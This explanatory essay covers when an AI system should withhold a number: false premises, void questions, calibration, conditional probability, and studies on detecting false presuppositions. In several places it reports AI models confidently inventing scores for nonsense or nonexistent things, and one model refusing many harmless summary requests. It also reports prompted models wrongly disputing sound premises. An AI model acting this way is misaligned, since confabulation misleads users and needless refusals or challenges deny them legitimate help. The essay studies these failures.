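# When an AI system should withhold a number instead of giving one

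## What a number claims and what it means to withhold one

People often ask AI systems for numbers, such as a score out of ten for a website, the probability that a bill passes, or an estimate of a dose. An AI system *withholds* a number when it gives none for the question as asked, even if it replies with other text. Machine learning researchers call this abstaining, and have studied it mainly as a way to reduce confident errors by language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Philosophers have worked for much longer on the related problems of when a careful thinker should take no side and what goes wrong when a question assumes something false. Both literatures are relevant because a system can lack a good number for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

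### Three requests for a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for three scores out of ten: the credibility of reuters.com, the credibility of gooddaytemple.com, and the "fiduciary intensity" of a paragraph in a board resolution.

Reuters is easy to rate for credibility. In the current version of *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked nine models from 2024 for ratings between 0 and 1. GPT-4o gave Reuters 1.0, and the other eight models all rated it above 0.9. A 7 out of 10 would be low, but it would be an answer, and anyone could compare it with the ratings that professional fact-checkers publish.

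Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news outlets, rates the credibility of gooddaytemple.com as "low". *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports that Meta's model Llama 3.3 also rated the site "low", on the grounds that it could find no information about it. The paper calls this result unreliable even though the labels match. That seems right, because the same model rated migrationcenter.co.uk, another site with an expert rating of "low", as "medium" based on a mistaken guess about the site's purpose.

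"Fiduciary intensity" is a made-up measure from BullshitBench, a set of nonsense questions written in real professional vocabulary. Company directors owe fiduciary duties, but lawyers don't measure the fiduciary intensity of a paragraph. *BullshitBench v2*, Ashita Orbis' critique of the test, quotes a reply from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reply begins by acknowledging that the term is not standard, then gives a definition and a scoring framework based on it.

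So an AI system can give a fluent "7 out of 10" for each of the three, with a sentence of explanation. How often it does this for a nonsense question depends heavily on the product. Arena, a site that compares AI models, published BullshitBench results for 88 model configurations from around spring 2026. The share of replies that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2 percent to 91 percent.

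A reply's surface features are little help in judging whether it is correct. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the small language model that Apple ships on its devices. They asked it 110 questions with false premises, and it answered 69 percent of them with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the model's confident correct answers from its confident wrong ones, using fifteen features that a user can see, such as length, hedging words and stated confidence. The classifier did barely better than chance. The 69 percent figure should not be generalized, because it comes from one model of about 3 billion parameters, and three others of similar size confabulated far less on the same questions (7 to 26 percent). The finding about surface features may generalize somewhat better, since they gave only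 weak signals for those three models as well.

### What the number asserts

Anyone who gives a 7 out of 10 claims that the thing exists, that the scale applies to it, and that they have grounds for choosing 7 over 4 or 9. The gooddaytemple score has no such grounds. The fiduciary score rates a real paragraph, but the scale doesn't apply because the property it is supposed to measure isn't real. A credibility score for a website that nobody built would fail to meet the first condition.

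Existence and scale are matters of the question. A *presupposition*, or premise, is what a question takes for granted and needs to be true before any direct answer can be right. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) offers "When did the CEO admit the fraud?" as an example: it presupposes a fraud and also an admission. If there was no fraud, every date is a wrong answer, and a system that supplies one has also vouched for the fraud. A *void question* is a question with no correct direct answer because something it presupposes is false. (Philosophers dispute whether a direct answer to such a question is false or neither true nor false. It is not correct on either view.)

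Whether there are grounds for a number depends on who is answering and when. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models abstain when they should, gives the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her. The dose is 50 milligrams for a 10-kilogram dog and 150 for a 30-kilogram dog, but the owner left out the weight. One more message with the weight would make the question answerable, whereas no further message would do that for the fiduciary question, so the user has to ask something else.

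A system can also be mistaken about whether it has grounds for a number. Yang and Menczer told their models to return −1 for any site they knew nothing about. Within each company's family of models, the larger ones returned −1 more often, and the smaller ones made more errors, including rating sites they had failed to identify. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. An instruction to withhold a rating when ignorant does not prevent this kind of error, because the model does know something, but about the wrong organisation.

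A missing score is also not the same as a low one. Llama 3.3 turned "found nothing" into "low", which is a claim about the website. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about the news, avoids this mistake by leaving responses that cite no sources out of its source-quality scoring instead of giving them a zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues sort their unanswerable questions into six scenarios: false premises, answers nobody knows, facts that may have changed since training, missing context, unclear intent, and subjective matters. Questions with false premises have no answer, while those with outdated facts or missing context have answers that the system cannot determine from the information it has. Subjective questions are harder to classify. "Score this poem out of ten" arguably has no usable scale until the user names some criteria.

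### Why good calibration does not settle the matter

Much of the research on trustworthy numbers concerns *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Whether a language model has beliefs is disputed, but researchers use either the probability the model states when asked or a figure computed from the probabilities it assigns to its own words. A system has good *calibration* when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70 percent of the claims it gives a probability of 70 percent are true.

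The usual way to turn such numbers into a decision is *selective prediction*, in which the system answers only when a confidence signal passes a threshold. The share of questions it still answers is its *coverage*. A threshold only helps if the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure of this is *AUROC*, the chance that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

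A system can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to drop. If it attaches 60 percent to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5. Apple's on-device model did badly on both measures. On ordinary factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100, 68 percent of its answers were confident and wrong, and the AUROC of its confidence was 0.47.

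Void questions are a more serious problem because they are left out of the calibration calculation. If a system gives "yes" a 70 percent probability on each of 100 yes-or-no questions, and 20 of them are void, its calibration is measured only on the other 80. If the outcome is yes for 56 of those 80, or exactly 70 percent, the system is perfectly calibrated. The result would be the same if it had put 99 percent on the 20 void questions or left them blank.

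Forecasting platforms face this problem in practice. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that a scoring rule computes a score from a prediction and an outcome. Without an outcome, there is nothing to compute. Metaculus closes a question as "Ambiguous" when the truth is too uncertain to establish, and as "Annulled" when the state of the world is clear but has overturned a key assumption of the question. Neither kind counts towards anyone's score. This is fair to forecasters, but it means that an excellent track record on the platform is no evidence that a forecaster can spot a question with a broken assumption.

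Counting the void questions as failures would not make calibration a test of whether a system withholds numbers when it should. In the example, the system would have 56 successes in 100, so its 70 percent would look overconfident. But it could restore perfect calibration by lowering every number to 56 percent. It would then be wrong about the 80 real questions, where 70 percent was right, and it would still give numbers for the 20 void ones. A system that could identify the void questions would do better, but calibration does not provide that ability.

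Evidence from actual models points the same way. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on real questions from a Reddit forum, half of them sound and half with a false presupposition. The models' ordinary answer confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. On a different benchmark, Wagner set limits on two errors, answering unanswerable questions and answering wrongly. Within both limits, an 8-billion-parameter model kept 31 percent of its correct answers with a single confidence threshold, and 75 percent with separate thresholds for whether the question had an answer and whether the model's answer was right. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may separate the groups better, although the logical gap in the example of the 100 questions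 does not depend on model size.

Even a perfect probability for a good question doesn't settle whether the system should answer. A 70% chance of being correct is enough for a pub quiz but far too low for a dog's medication dose. The *answering threshold* is the probability of being correct above which answering is better than abstaining, and it depends on how bad a wrong answer would be.

### Withholding, refusing and hedging

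A *refusal* is a decision to decline on grounds of policy or harm, and the system may still have an excellent answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives an example. The testing company Vals AI ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions and passed any question that model refused to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. The combined score was 93.18 percent, but it fell to 55.56 percent when refusals were counted as failures. Because the older model correctly answered the questions that account for this gap, the gap reflects policy rather than a lack of knowledge.

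A model that readily refuses requests may still answer questions when it should withhold an answer. The Apple model that answered 69 percent of the false-premise questions also refused 18 percent of 310 harmless requests for a summary.

A *hedge* differs from withholding because it still gives a number. A system that replies "Around 7, though it is hard to be certain" has answered, and a user who copies the reply into a spreadsheet enters a 7.

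Research papers draw these distinctions differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses "refusal" for declining to answer from flawed source material, which is withholding in the sense used here. Kirichenko and colleagues set policy refusals aside but count a response that communicates uncertainty or caveats as abstention, so a 7 given with caveats could count. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, counts both harm-based refusals and expressions of uncertainty as abstention, and treats reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions. That last choice is a poor fit for void questions. Telling the user that no such quantity as fiduciary intensity exists, and offering to assess the paragraph for clarity instead, withholds the number and is probably the most useful reply available.

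*Suspended judgment* is a neutral stance reached by considering a question, whereas withholding is something a system does with its output. A cautious adviser may be 80 percent sure of an answer and still withhold it because being wrong would be ruinous. Someone who rejects the fiduciary question isn't neutral between a 3 and an 8 either, since they think there is no score at all.

### The order of the decisions

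The survey by Wen and colleagues introduced a common division of the reasons to abstain into query, model and human values. A system may abstain because of the nature of the question, the limits of its own knowledge, or a conflict between an answer and safety, privacy or other values. Each of these gets a score between 0 and 1. The system abstains fully if any score is 0, answers fully if all are 1, and otherwise follows a rule the designer chooses.

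The human-values branch mostly concerns refusal. The other two branches need finer divisions before they can guide anyone who wants a number. "Query" covers ambiguous and incomplete questions as well as those beyond all human knowledge, and a void question needs different treatment from any of these. The seriousness of an error has no separate term, so the designer's rule has to account for it.

A more practical order is to ask first whether the question has an answer, since no evidence can establish a score for a property that does not exist. If it has one, the second question is whether the system's evidence supports a number, only a range, or nothing. The third is how much harm an error would do, because the system needs to weigh that against the probability of error when deciding whether to answer. The fourth is an engineering question, whether the model can apply the rule. "Answer above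 90 percent" is useless to a model that states about 99 percent confidence whatever it is asked. The last is what to give in place of the number. The system needs to ask the dog's owner what the dog weighs, and to tell the person who wrote the board resolution that the measure does not exist.

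## Deciding whether the question has an answer

France has no king, so philosophers have long used the sentence "The present king of France is bald" to test theories about false presuppositions. The two main theories disagree about whether the sentence is false, and this affects what a system should reply when someone asks for a probability.

### False, or neither true nor false

Bertrand Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, held that "the present King of France is bald" is plainly false. On Russell's analysis, the sentence means that exactly one entity is now king of France and that this entity is bald. No such entity exists, so the sentence is false, and it stays false whatever property replaces baldness, including "scores 7 out of 10" and "scores 2 out of 10".

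The negation, "The present king of France is not bald," is harder. If the original sentence is false, its negation should be true, yet Russell pointed out that the king wouldn't be on a list of everything that is not bald. He resolved this by separating two readings of the negation. It can mean that France has a king who isn't bald, which is false, or that it is false that France has a bald king, which is true. Logicians call this a difference of *scope* because it depends on how much of the sentence the "not" covers.

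In *On Referring* (1950), Strawson replied that a sentence like this can lack a truth value. A speaker must refer to someone to say something true or false about them, and a speaker who talks about the present king of France refers to no one. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) says that sentence A presupposes sentence B if B is true whenever A is either true or false. So "France has a king" must be true for "The king of France is bald" to be true or false.

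In *Questions* (1969), the logician Nuel Belnap discussed how a question can "fail to arise". His later book with Steel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, defined a question's presupposition as a statement that must be true for the question to have a true answer. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place. Its direct answers, which give exactly the information the asker wants, are "There was a quorum" and "There was no quorum". Wiśniewski notes in *Semantics of Questions* that a direct answer can be false. If nobody held a meeting, both answers are wrong, and the right reply is "The meeting did not take place". Belnap and Steel call this a *corrective answer* and do not count it as a direct one.

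When someone asks for a score out of ten, every number on the scale is a direct answer, so a system can't express doubt about the question's premise by giving a 2 instead of a 9.

### What happens to the probabilities

Suppose a user asks how probable it is that the present king of France is bald, and then how probable it is that he is not. On Russell's view, the first probability is 0, and the second is 1 if "not" applies to the whole sentence and 0 if it applies only to "bald". On Strawson's view, neither sentence has a probability, because a sentence's probability is the probability that it is true, and neither can be true while France has no king.

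The difference is easier to see when the premise is merely doubtful. For example, the system might estimate a 5 percent chance that a small island still has a king and, if it does, a 40 percent chance that he is bald.

| Sentence and view | France (no king) | The island (5 percent chance of a king) |
|---|---|---|
| "The king is bald", Russell | 0 | 0.02 |
| "The king is not bald", Russell, meaning there is a king and he isn't bald | 0 | 0.03 |
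| "The king is not bald", Russell, meaning it is false that there is a bald king | 1 | 0.98 |
| Both sentences, Strawson | no value | true or false only if there is a king |

A system that answers "98 percent" to "How likely is it that the king isn't bald?" is correct on one of Russell's readings, but most people would conclude from the answer that the island has a king who isn't bald.

On Strawson's view, "The king is bald" is true with probability 0.02, false with probability 0.03, and neither with probability 0.95. The asker presumably wants to know about the cases where there is a king. Dividing 0.02 and 0.03 by their total of 0.05 gives 0.4 and 0.6, which add to 1, as the probabilities of a sentence and its negation normally do. These are the *conditional probabilities* that the king is or isn't bald, given that he exists.

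### Conditional probability as a bet with a refund

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained probabilities as prices for bets. A person who gives rain a probability of 0.4 regards 40 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, describes how de Finetti extended this in 1936 to statements of the form "if H, then A". Such a statement is true if H and A are both true, false if H is true and A is false, and void if H is false. A bet on the statement is accordingly won, lost or called off, with the stake returned if it is called off.

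The same arrangement works for quantities, including scores. In lecture slides, Gilio (2022) defines a bet on an unknown number X that takes effect only if H is true. The bettor pays a price μ, then receives X if H is true or gets μ back if H is false. The fair price is the value the bettor expects X to have if H is true.

Treating a failed premise as a score of zero confuses a refund with a payout of zero. Someone who pays 7 dollars for a bet loses nothing if the bet is refunded, but loses the 7 dollars if the payout is zero.

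### A premise with a probability of 0.05

Suppose a user asks a system to rate a report out of ten that a research institute supposedly published last year. The system finds no trace of the report and estimates a 0.05 probability that it exists. The system has detailed information about the institute's other reports and estimates that it would rate this one 7 if it exists.

Suppose a user asks an AI system to rate the quality of a report that the system thinks is very unlikely to exist. The system could answer 7, its best estimate of the quality if the report does exist, but that answer would also imply that the report exists.

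An AI system can't account for doubt about whether a report exists by multiplying the report's score by the probability that it exists, as people do with prizes when they calculate expected values for lotteries. With a score of 7 and a probability of 0.05, this gives 0.05 × 7 = 0.35. But the full calculation is 0.05 × 7 + 0.95 × k, where k is the score of a report that does not exist, so getting 0.35 requires setting k to zero. If k were 5, the middle of the scale, the result would be 5.1, and if k were 10, it would be 9.85. No value of k is right because a report that does not exist has no score.

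The system could instead give both numbers, a 5 percent chance that the report exists and a rating of about 7 if it does. I would compare the three replies over 100 such questions, five of which are about real reports that deserve a 7.

Suppose an AI system is asked to score 100 reports, but only five exist, and each of those deserves a 7. If it answers 7 every time, it scores the five real reports correctly and invents a score for the other 95. If it answers 0.35, the average when missing reports count as zero, it is wrong every time, because the real reports deserve a 7 and the rest have no score. It is right every time if it says that 5 percent of the reports exist and that those deserve a 7.

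Betting prices lead to the same answer. If the bet is refunded when there is no report, the expected gain from paying μ is 0.05 × (7 − μ) + 0.95 × 0, which is zero only when μ is 7. Without a refund, the fair price is 0.35. So 0.35 is the correct answer to a different question, such as how much to set aside for a prize that pays the institute a dollar per point and nothing if there is no report. It is not a possible rating on a scale that starts at 1. Gilio's test of *coherence* rules out prices that guarantee a gain or a loss whenever the bet goes ahead. It therefore rules out 0.35 for the refundable bet, because a bettor who pays 0.35 for something worth at least 1 is guaranteed a gain.

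The conditional rating would be 7 whether the probability of the premise were 0.5 or 0.95, so the system has to state separately how likely the premise is to be true. The rating also has to account for what would follow if the premise were true. If the report does exist, a well-informed system may never have come across it because few people thought it worth citing, in which case the 7 should already reflect that.

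### Premises with no probability, or a probability of zero

If the probability of the premise is exactly zero, the expected gain is zero at every price, so this method no longer picks out a number. The textbook formula for the probability of A given B doesn't give one either, because it divides the probability that both hold by the probability of B, which is zero here.

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argued that the ratio formula is an inadequate account of conditional probability because it gives no value when the condition has probability zero. If a point is picked at random on a perfectly spherical Earth, the probability that it lies on the equator is zero, because the equator has no area. Yet given that the point is on the equator, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere is surely one half. Similarly, someone who has seen a die land on an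 odd number gives "even" a probability of zero, but can still say that, given that it landed even, it is certain to have landed even.

Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, concluded that probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are mostly more trouble than they are worth. A system might be asked, for instance, how likely a random point on a globe is to be in the western hemisphere, given that it is on the equator. A natural way to get the answer is to take thinner and thinner strips around the equator, but Hájek acknowledged that strips that are fatter in the west give an answer above one half. This dispute rarely matters for a system that answers ordinary questions, because few of the premises of those questions have a probability of exactly zero.

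Another of Hájek's arguments is more useful in practice. Given that Hájek tosses a fair coin, the probability of heads is one half. But the reader has no information about whether Hájek will toss it and, Hájek argued, can reasonably assign no probability to the toss, which leaves a *probability gap*. Filling the gap with one half, because a toss either happens or doesn't, leads to contradictions. The same reasoning gives a probability of one half that Hájek tosses the coin while whistling "Waltzing Matilda", and one half that Hájek tosses it while singing "The Star-Spangled Banner". Nobody can do both at once, so the two probabilities add up to one, which would make a toss certain and contradict the original one half.

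"Hájek will toss the coin" is true or false, but there is no basis for giving it a probability. This differs from the gap Strawson described, in which a statement is neither true nor false. A system can therefore give a good conditional answer without any view on the condition. For example, a user might ask how long their commute would be if they took a job in Leeds. The system can work out the journey time without estimating the chance that they take the job.

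An AI system can give a conditional answer only when the condition would provide some basis for an estimate. If the institute's report exists, its quality is probably similar to that of the institute's other work. But even if "fiduciary intensity" is a real property, the system has no basis for scoring a paragraph 3 rather than 8, so it has no conditional rating to report.

### Sorting the failures

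Some questions are void because the thing they ask about does not exist. The missing report is one example, and Muhamed and colleagues give another, a question about a company's non-existent "Mars division". Names and phrases beginning with "the" usually presuppose that the thing exists. The system can often give a conditional rating, because it may know a good deal about similar things.

In other cases the thing exists but the scale does not apply to it. The property may be invented, like fiduciary intensity, or it may be real but belong to other kinds of things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on presupposition, "Julius is a bachelor" presupposes that Julius is an adult male. The question "How many years has Julius been a bachelor?" therefore has no good answer if Julius is a dog.

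A question may also have no answer because *the event or cause it presupposes never occurred*. Small words such as "stopped" often introduce these premises. "How long is it since China stopped stockpiling metals?" presupposes both that China used to stockpile them and that it no longer does. A system can usually look up such premises, and either one may be false while the other is true.

Finally, the question may be *underspecified*. Someone who asks for the population of Springfield has probably forgotten that there are many Springfields. Russell's theory treats this like the case of the missing king, because "the" requires exactly one thing, not none or several. The two cases are very different for a system, because the person asking about Springfield almost certainly has one town in mind. Even if the question has no answer as worded, the intended question does, and the system only needs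 to find out which town they mean. The dog owner who left out the dog's weight is in the same position.

Several of the six categories of defect in Muhamed and colleagues' test are problems with the evidence, and a question with one of these defects can still have an answer. If one document puts a company's revenue at $10 million and another at $12 million, the company still has a revenue. A city has an average income even if the system's documents contain only two residents' salaries. The test also defines a false premise as one that the supplied documents contradict. That definition is sensible for a test, but such a premise may still be true, because documents can be wrong and a company may have a division that they never mention.

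### False premises that still leave a number

"How much did crime fall last year?" has an answer even if crime rose. If recorded offences went from 100,000 to 104,000, the fall was −4,000 offences, or −4 percent. Russell's paper contains a useful parallel. Russell read "m − n" as "the number which, added to n, gives m", and pointed out that a statement about m − n is false if there is no such number. No counting number fits that description for 3 − 5, but −2 does if negative numbers are allowed.

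By Belnap and Steel's definition, the question of how much crime fell does not presuppose that crime fell, because it has a true direct answer, a negative number, even though crime rose. The person who asked it did presuppose this. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker made this distinction central to the subject by asking what speakers presuppose instead of what sentences do. A good reply gives the number and also says that crime rose, since a reader who overlooks the minus sign would otherwise think it fell. "When did crime begin to fall?" has no true direct answer in this case, because there is no date to give.

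Zero can be a true answer, but it can also mislead. If an advertising campaign ran and had no effect, it added 0 percent to sales. If the company never ran the campaign, it is arguably still true that the campaign added nothing, but a bare 0 would suggest that it ran and failed. It is better to reply that there was no campaign.

Strawson pointed out in 1964 that a sentence can refer to something that doesn't exist and still be false. If a town has no swimming pool, it seems natural to call "Jones spent the morning at the local swimming pool" false. Strawson's explanation was that the sentence is about Jones and what he did that morning, not about the pool. "The king of France is bald" is normally about the king, so if there is no king, there is nothing for it to be true or false about. The same sentence seems more plainly false as a reply to someone who wants examples of famous bald people.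 The distinction also applies to ratings. "How credible is this site?" has no answer if the site doesn't exist, but "How many of these ten sites are more credible than Reuters?" still has one if one of the ten doesn't exist. The nonexistent site doesn't count toward the total, although the user would want to know that it is on the list.

Some false premises are harmless because they are incidental to what the asker wants to know. The encyclopedia's example is the statement that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap "managed to be born" on May 18, 1891, which wrongly suggests that being born took him some effort. Anyone who asks what year Carnap managed to be born should still get the answer 1891.

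### When the user wants the premise taken as given

When a user writes "suppose" or "assume", sets a puzzle or asks about a novel, the premise does not have to be true of the real world. If a maths problem says that a train leaves at nine o'clock and travels at 80 kilometres an hour, and asks when it will have covered 120 kilometres, the answer is half past ten even though the train does not exist. A system that objected to the premise would have misunderstood the exercise. Lewis, in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), observed that people in a conversation may take things for granted sincerely or only "for the sake of the argument".

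The question "If the bill passes, how much will premiums rise?" does not presuppose that the bill will pass. A reply that it won't pass removes the reason for asking but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on questions points out, does not resolve the question as the asker intended. A user planning for both outcomes still needs the conditional estimate.

People also introduce premises without announcing them, and listeners usually accept them. Lewis called this *accommodation*. His rule, which the linguist Abbott quotes, is that when a statement requires a presupposition, the presupposition takes effect at that moment, other things being equal and "within certain limits". For example, when someone mentions their sister, listeners don't ask for proof that she exists. A system should likewise accept that a user has a dog that weighs 12 kilograms, because it has no reason to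 doubt this and the user is much better placed to know.

Accommodation, or accepting what a sentence takes for granted, has limits that matter when a question has a false premise. *Philosophy of Language*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, discusses whether accommodation can only fill gaps in our beliefs or can also make us reject what we already believe. Filling a gap seems reasonable, but overturning a well-supported belief because of a question's wording does not. Plausibility also matters. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, point out that a listener who knows nothing about a speaker's pets will more readily accept "I have to take my dog to the vet" than the same sentence about a penguin. They tested models on blatantly false premises about German politicians, which Mistral's 7-billion-parameter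 model rejected only about 2 percent of the time.

Stipulating a premise does not always make a question answerable. If a user writes "Suppose fiduciary intensity is real, and score this paragraph," the system still has no way to calculate a score. If the user defines fiduciary intensity as the number of times the paragraph uses the word "duty", the system should give the count. That count is correct under the user's definition, but it doesn't show how company lawyers would judge the paragraph.

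### A sequence of checks

Writing down a possible answer and its negation helps show what a question presupposes. "The CEO admitted the fraud in March" and "The CEO did not admit the fraud in March" both presuppose that there was a fraud. This negation test is standard in linguistics but imperfect. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "Is the pie tasty?" does not. The encyclopedia's entry on presupposition therefore recommends trying several constructions.

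The order of the checks also matters. *The King of France* (2013), a blog post, works through Russell's example in dependent type theory, a formal language in which every term must belong to a type. Its rules do not allow anyone to introduce the term "the king of France" until they have established that France is a country and has exactly one king. Only then can they discuss his hair. An AI system can follow much the same order:

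1. Write down a sample answer and list what it takes for granted.
2. Set aside anything the user has stipulated, and anything about their own life that there is no reason to doubt. Calculate from those premises as given.
3. Check that the thing exists. If several things fit the description, ask which one the user means.
4. Check that the property is real and applies to this kind of thing. If it doesn't, withhold the score unless the user supplies a workable definition.
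5. Check that any event or cause in the question occurred. If it didn't, see whether zero or a negative number is literally true, and give it only together with the correction.
6. If a premise is doubtful, estimate its probability separately from the answer. If the premise would settle the number, give both figures without multiplying them.

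## Detecting false premises in the questions an AI system receives

A system can only run those checks if it detects that a question needs them. Looking for answers in which the model has little confidence mostly fails to catch false premises, though it would be the easiest method because developers often compute confidence anyway.

### Why a model can be confident about a false premise

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. A common measure of its confidence in an answer is the average log-probability of the words it chose, which reflects how strongly it favored that answer over the alternatives. If a model is unsure whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, it splits its probability between them and its confidence falls. But if someone asks why a chief executive resigned when she didn't, the main competing answers are all reasons for resigning,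 such as ill health or a better job. Their probabilities are conditional on the wording of the question, which presupposes the resignation, so the model's confidence can be high if one reason is a much more natural continuation than the rest. In the earlier example of the report that probably doesn't exist, this measure would reflect confidence in the 7 and carry no information about the 5 percent.

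Wagner tested this by sorting questions into those a model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly, and those that had no answer. The questions came from SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes factual questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. Each of the five models received 240 or 300 questions, half of them unanswerable. For the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, average confidence in standardised units was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. Confidence separated correct answers from the other two groups, but it did not distinguish wrong answers from unanswerable questions.

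Across the five models, a classifier trained on answer confidence separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. The AUROC was low partly because the models got just 28 to 42 percent of the answerable questions right, so most of the "answerable" group consisted of low-confidence mistakes. A more accurate model would probably have a higher AUROC.

Wagner also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes as it processes the question. The probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 0.99. It grouped the questions that models got wrong with the ones they got right, even when Wagner trained it without any of the wrong answers, so it was not simply detecting difficulty.

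A probe can score very well on SelfAware by recognising a question's genre, because philosophical questions use different words from trivia questions. A classifier that saw only the words of each question, with no language model involved, reached 0.87. Wagner reports this and does not treat the scores of 0.97 to 0.99 as a clean measure of anything internal to the model.

In another control, Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries. Answer confidence did separate the two, at 0.90, because the model was less confident about names it had never seen. Answer confidence is therefore least useful for detecting false claims about familiar things, which users are also more likely to make by accident.

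### A test on real questions

CREPE is a better test because its questions all come from one source, the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask for simple explanations. Yu and colleagues built it in 2023, and annotators found a false presupposition in about a quarter of the questions. Wagner gave each model 500 questions with false presuppositions and 500 without. Answer confidence was close to useless on this test, and Wagner also tried several other signals.

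| Signal | AUROC for detecting a false premise, across five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Model's rating of its own answer as true or false | 0.54–0.58 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| Model's reply when asked if it can answer correctly | 0.54–0.66 |
| Model's reply when asked if the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Probe of the hidden state, trained classifier | 0.69–0.73 |
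| Probe of the hidden state, difference of averages | 0.74–0.78 |

The last row shows the simplest kind of probe. It computes the average hidden state for false-premise questions and the average for sound ones, then scores a new question by where its hidden state falls along the line between the two averages.

Asking a model directly whether a question is sound helped a little on four of the five models. On the fifth, Qwen2.5-3B, it did worse than chance because the model labeled nearly every question sound. On average, Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions a 93 percent probability of being sound and false-premise questions 84 percent.

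The probes found something that neither the models' answers nor the vocabulary revealed, but their score of 0.78 is modest. Wagner tested its practical value by setting a threshold meant to let through at most 15 percent of false-premise questions. Four of the five models passed a statistical check of that limit, but they answered only 9 to 25 percent of the sound questions, which is too few for a usable product.

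### Telling the model to check

Developers often try to make a model catch false premises by adding a sentence to the prompt. Wagner tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE. With an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly disputed none of the false premises. When the prompt told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it disputed 74 percent of them, but it also disputed 57 percent of the sound questions. In one case, it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B did worse, disputing 76 percent of the false premises and 78 percent of the sound questions. The instruction made both models dispute more questions without making them better at telling which premises were false.

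A probe can be used to select which questions get the checking prompt. Wagner gave that prompt only to the 35 percent of questions that the probe rated most likely to contain a false premise, and the ordinary prompt to the rest. Llama then disputed 42 percent of false premises and 14 percent of sound questions. When Wagner chose the 35 percent at random, Llama disputed 26 percent of false premises and 20 percent of sound questions, so the improvement came from the probe and not just from checking less often.

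How useful this is depends on how common false premises are. Half the questions in Wagner's test had one, compared with about a quarter of CREPE's forum questions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 real chatbot questions by hand and found false presuppositions in about 13. The table applies Wagner's rates for Llama to all three proportions.

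| Policy | Share of challenges that are right, if half the questions have a false premise | If a quarter do | If 13 percent do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every question | 56% | 30% | 16% |
| Check those the probe picks | 75% | 50% | 31% |

At the rate that Wang and colleagues found, even with the probe about two in three challenges would be *false challenges*, which dispute a sound premise. Wagner writes in the abstract that the probe triples precision, but on the test precision rose from 56 to 75 percent. The ratio of right to wrong challenges rose from 1.3 to 3.

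A challenge to a false premise can also be wrong in its details. When Llama checked every question, an automatic comparison with CREPE's reference corrections confirmed only 53 percent of its explicit challenges to false premises. The share that were correct is probably higher, because some of the others may have been good corrections worded differently from the references.

The problem also affects larger models. Wang and colleagues compared several published methods for catching false premises, using four open models of around 8 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Methods that caught more false premises nearly always disputed more true ones. When the researchers weighted the results by their estimate that 13 percent of questions contain false premises, answering every question scored best. They counted missing a false premise and disputing a true one as equally bad, and they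 point out that false premises may be more common in fields such as medicine and law, where users know less.

The researchers traced the problem to fact-checking. Many of the methods first list a question's presuppositions and then judge each one true or false. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search recognised 96 percent of the false presuppositions but accepted only 31 percent of the true ones. On simple facts from Wikidata, a public database, it recognised 94 percent of the false ones and accepted 76 percent of the true ones. Even with 76 percent accepted, a question with three true presuppositions would go unchallenged only 44 percent of the time, if the errors were independent.

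Wang and colleagues think the models reject whatever they cannot prove. This is like Llama 3.3 rating a website "low" because it found nothing about the site. More documents did not reliably help. Gemini accepted 74 percent of the true Wikidata presuppositions with no documents and 66 percent with every passage the researchers had collected.

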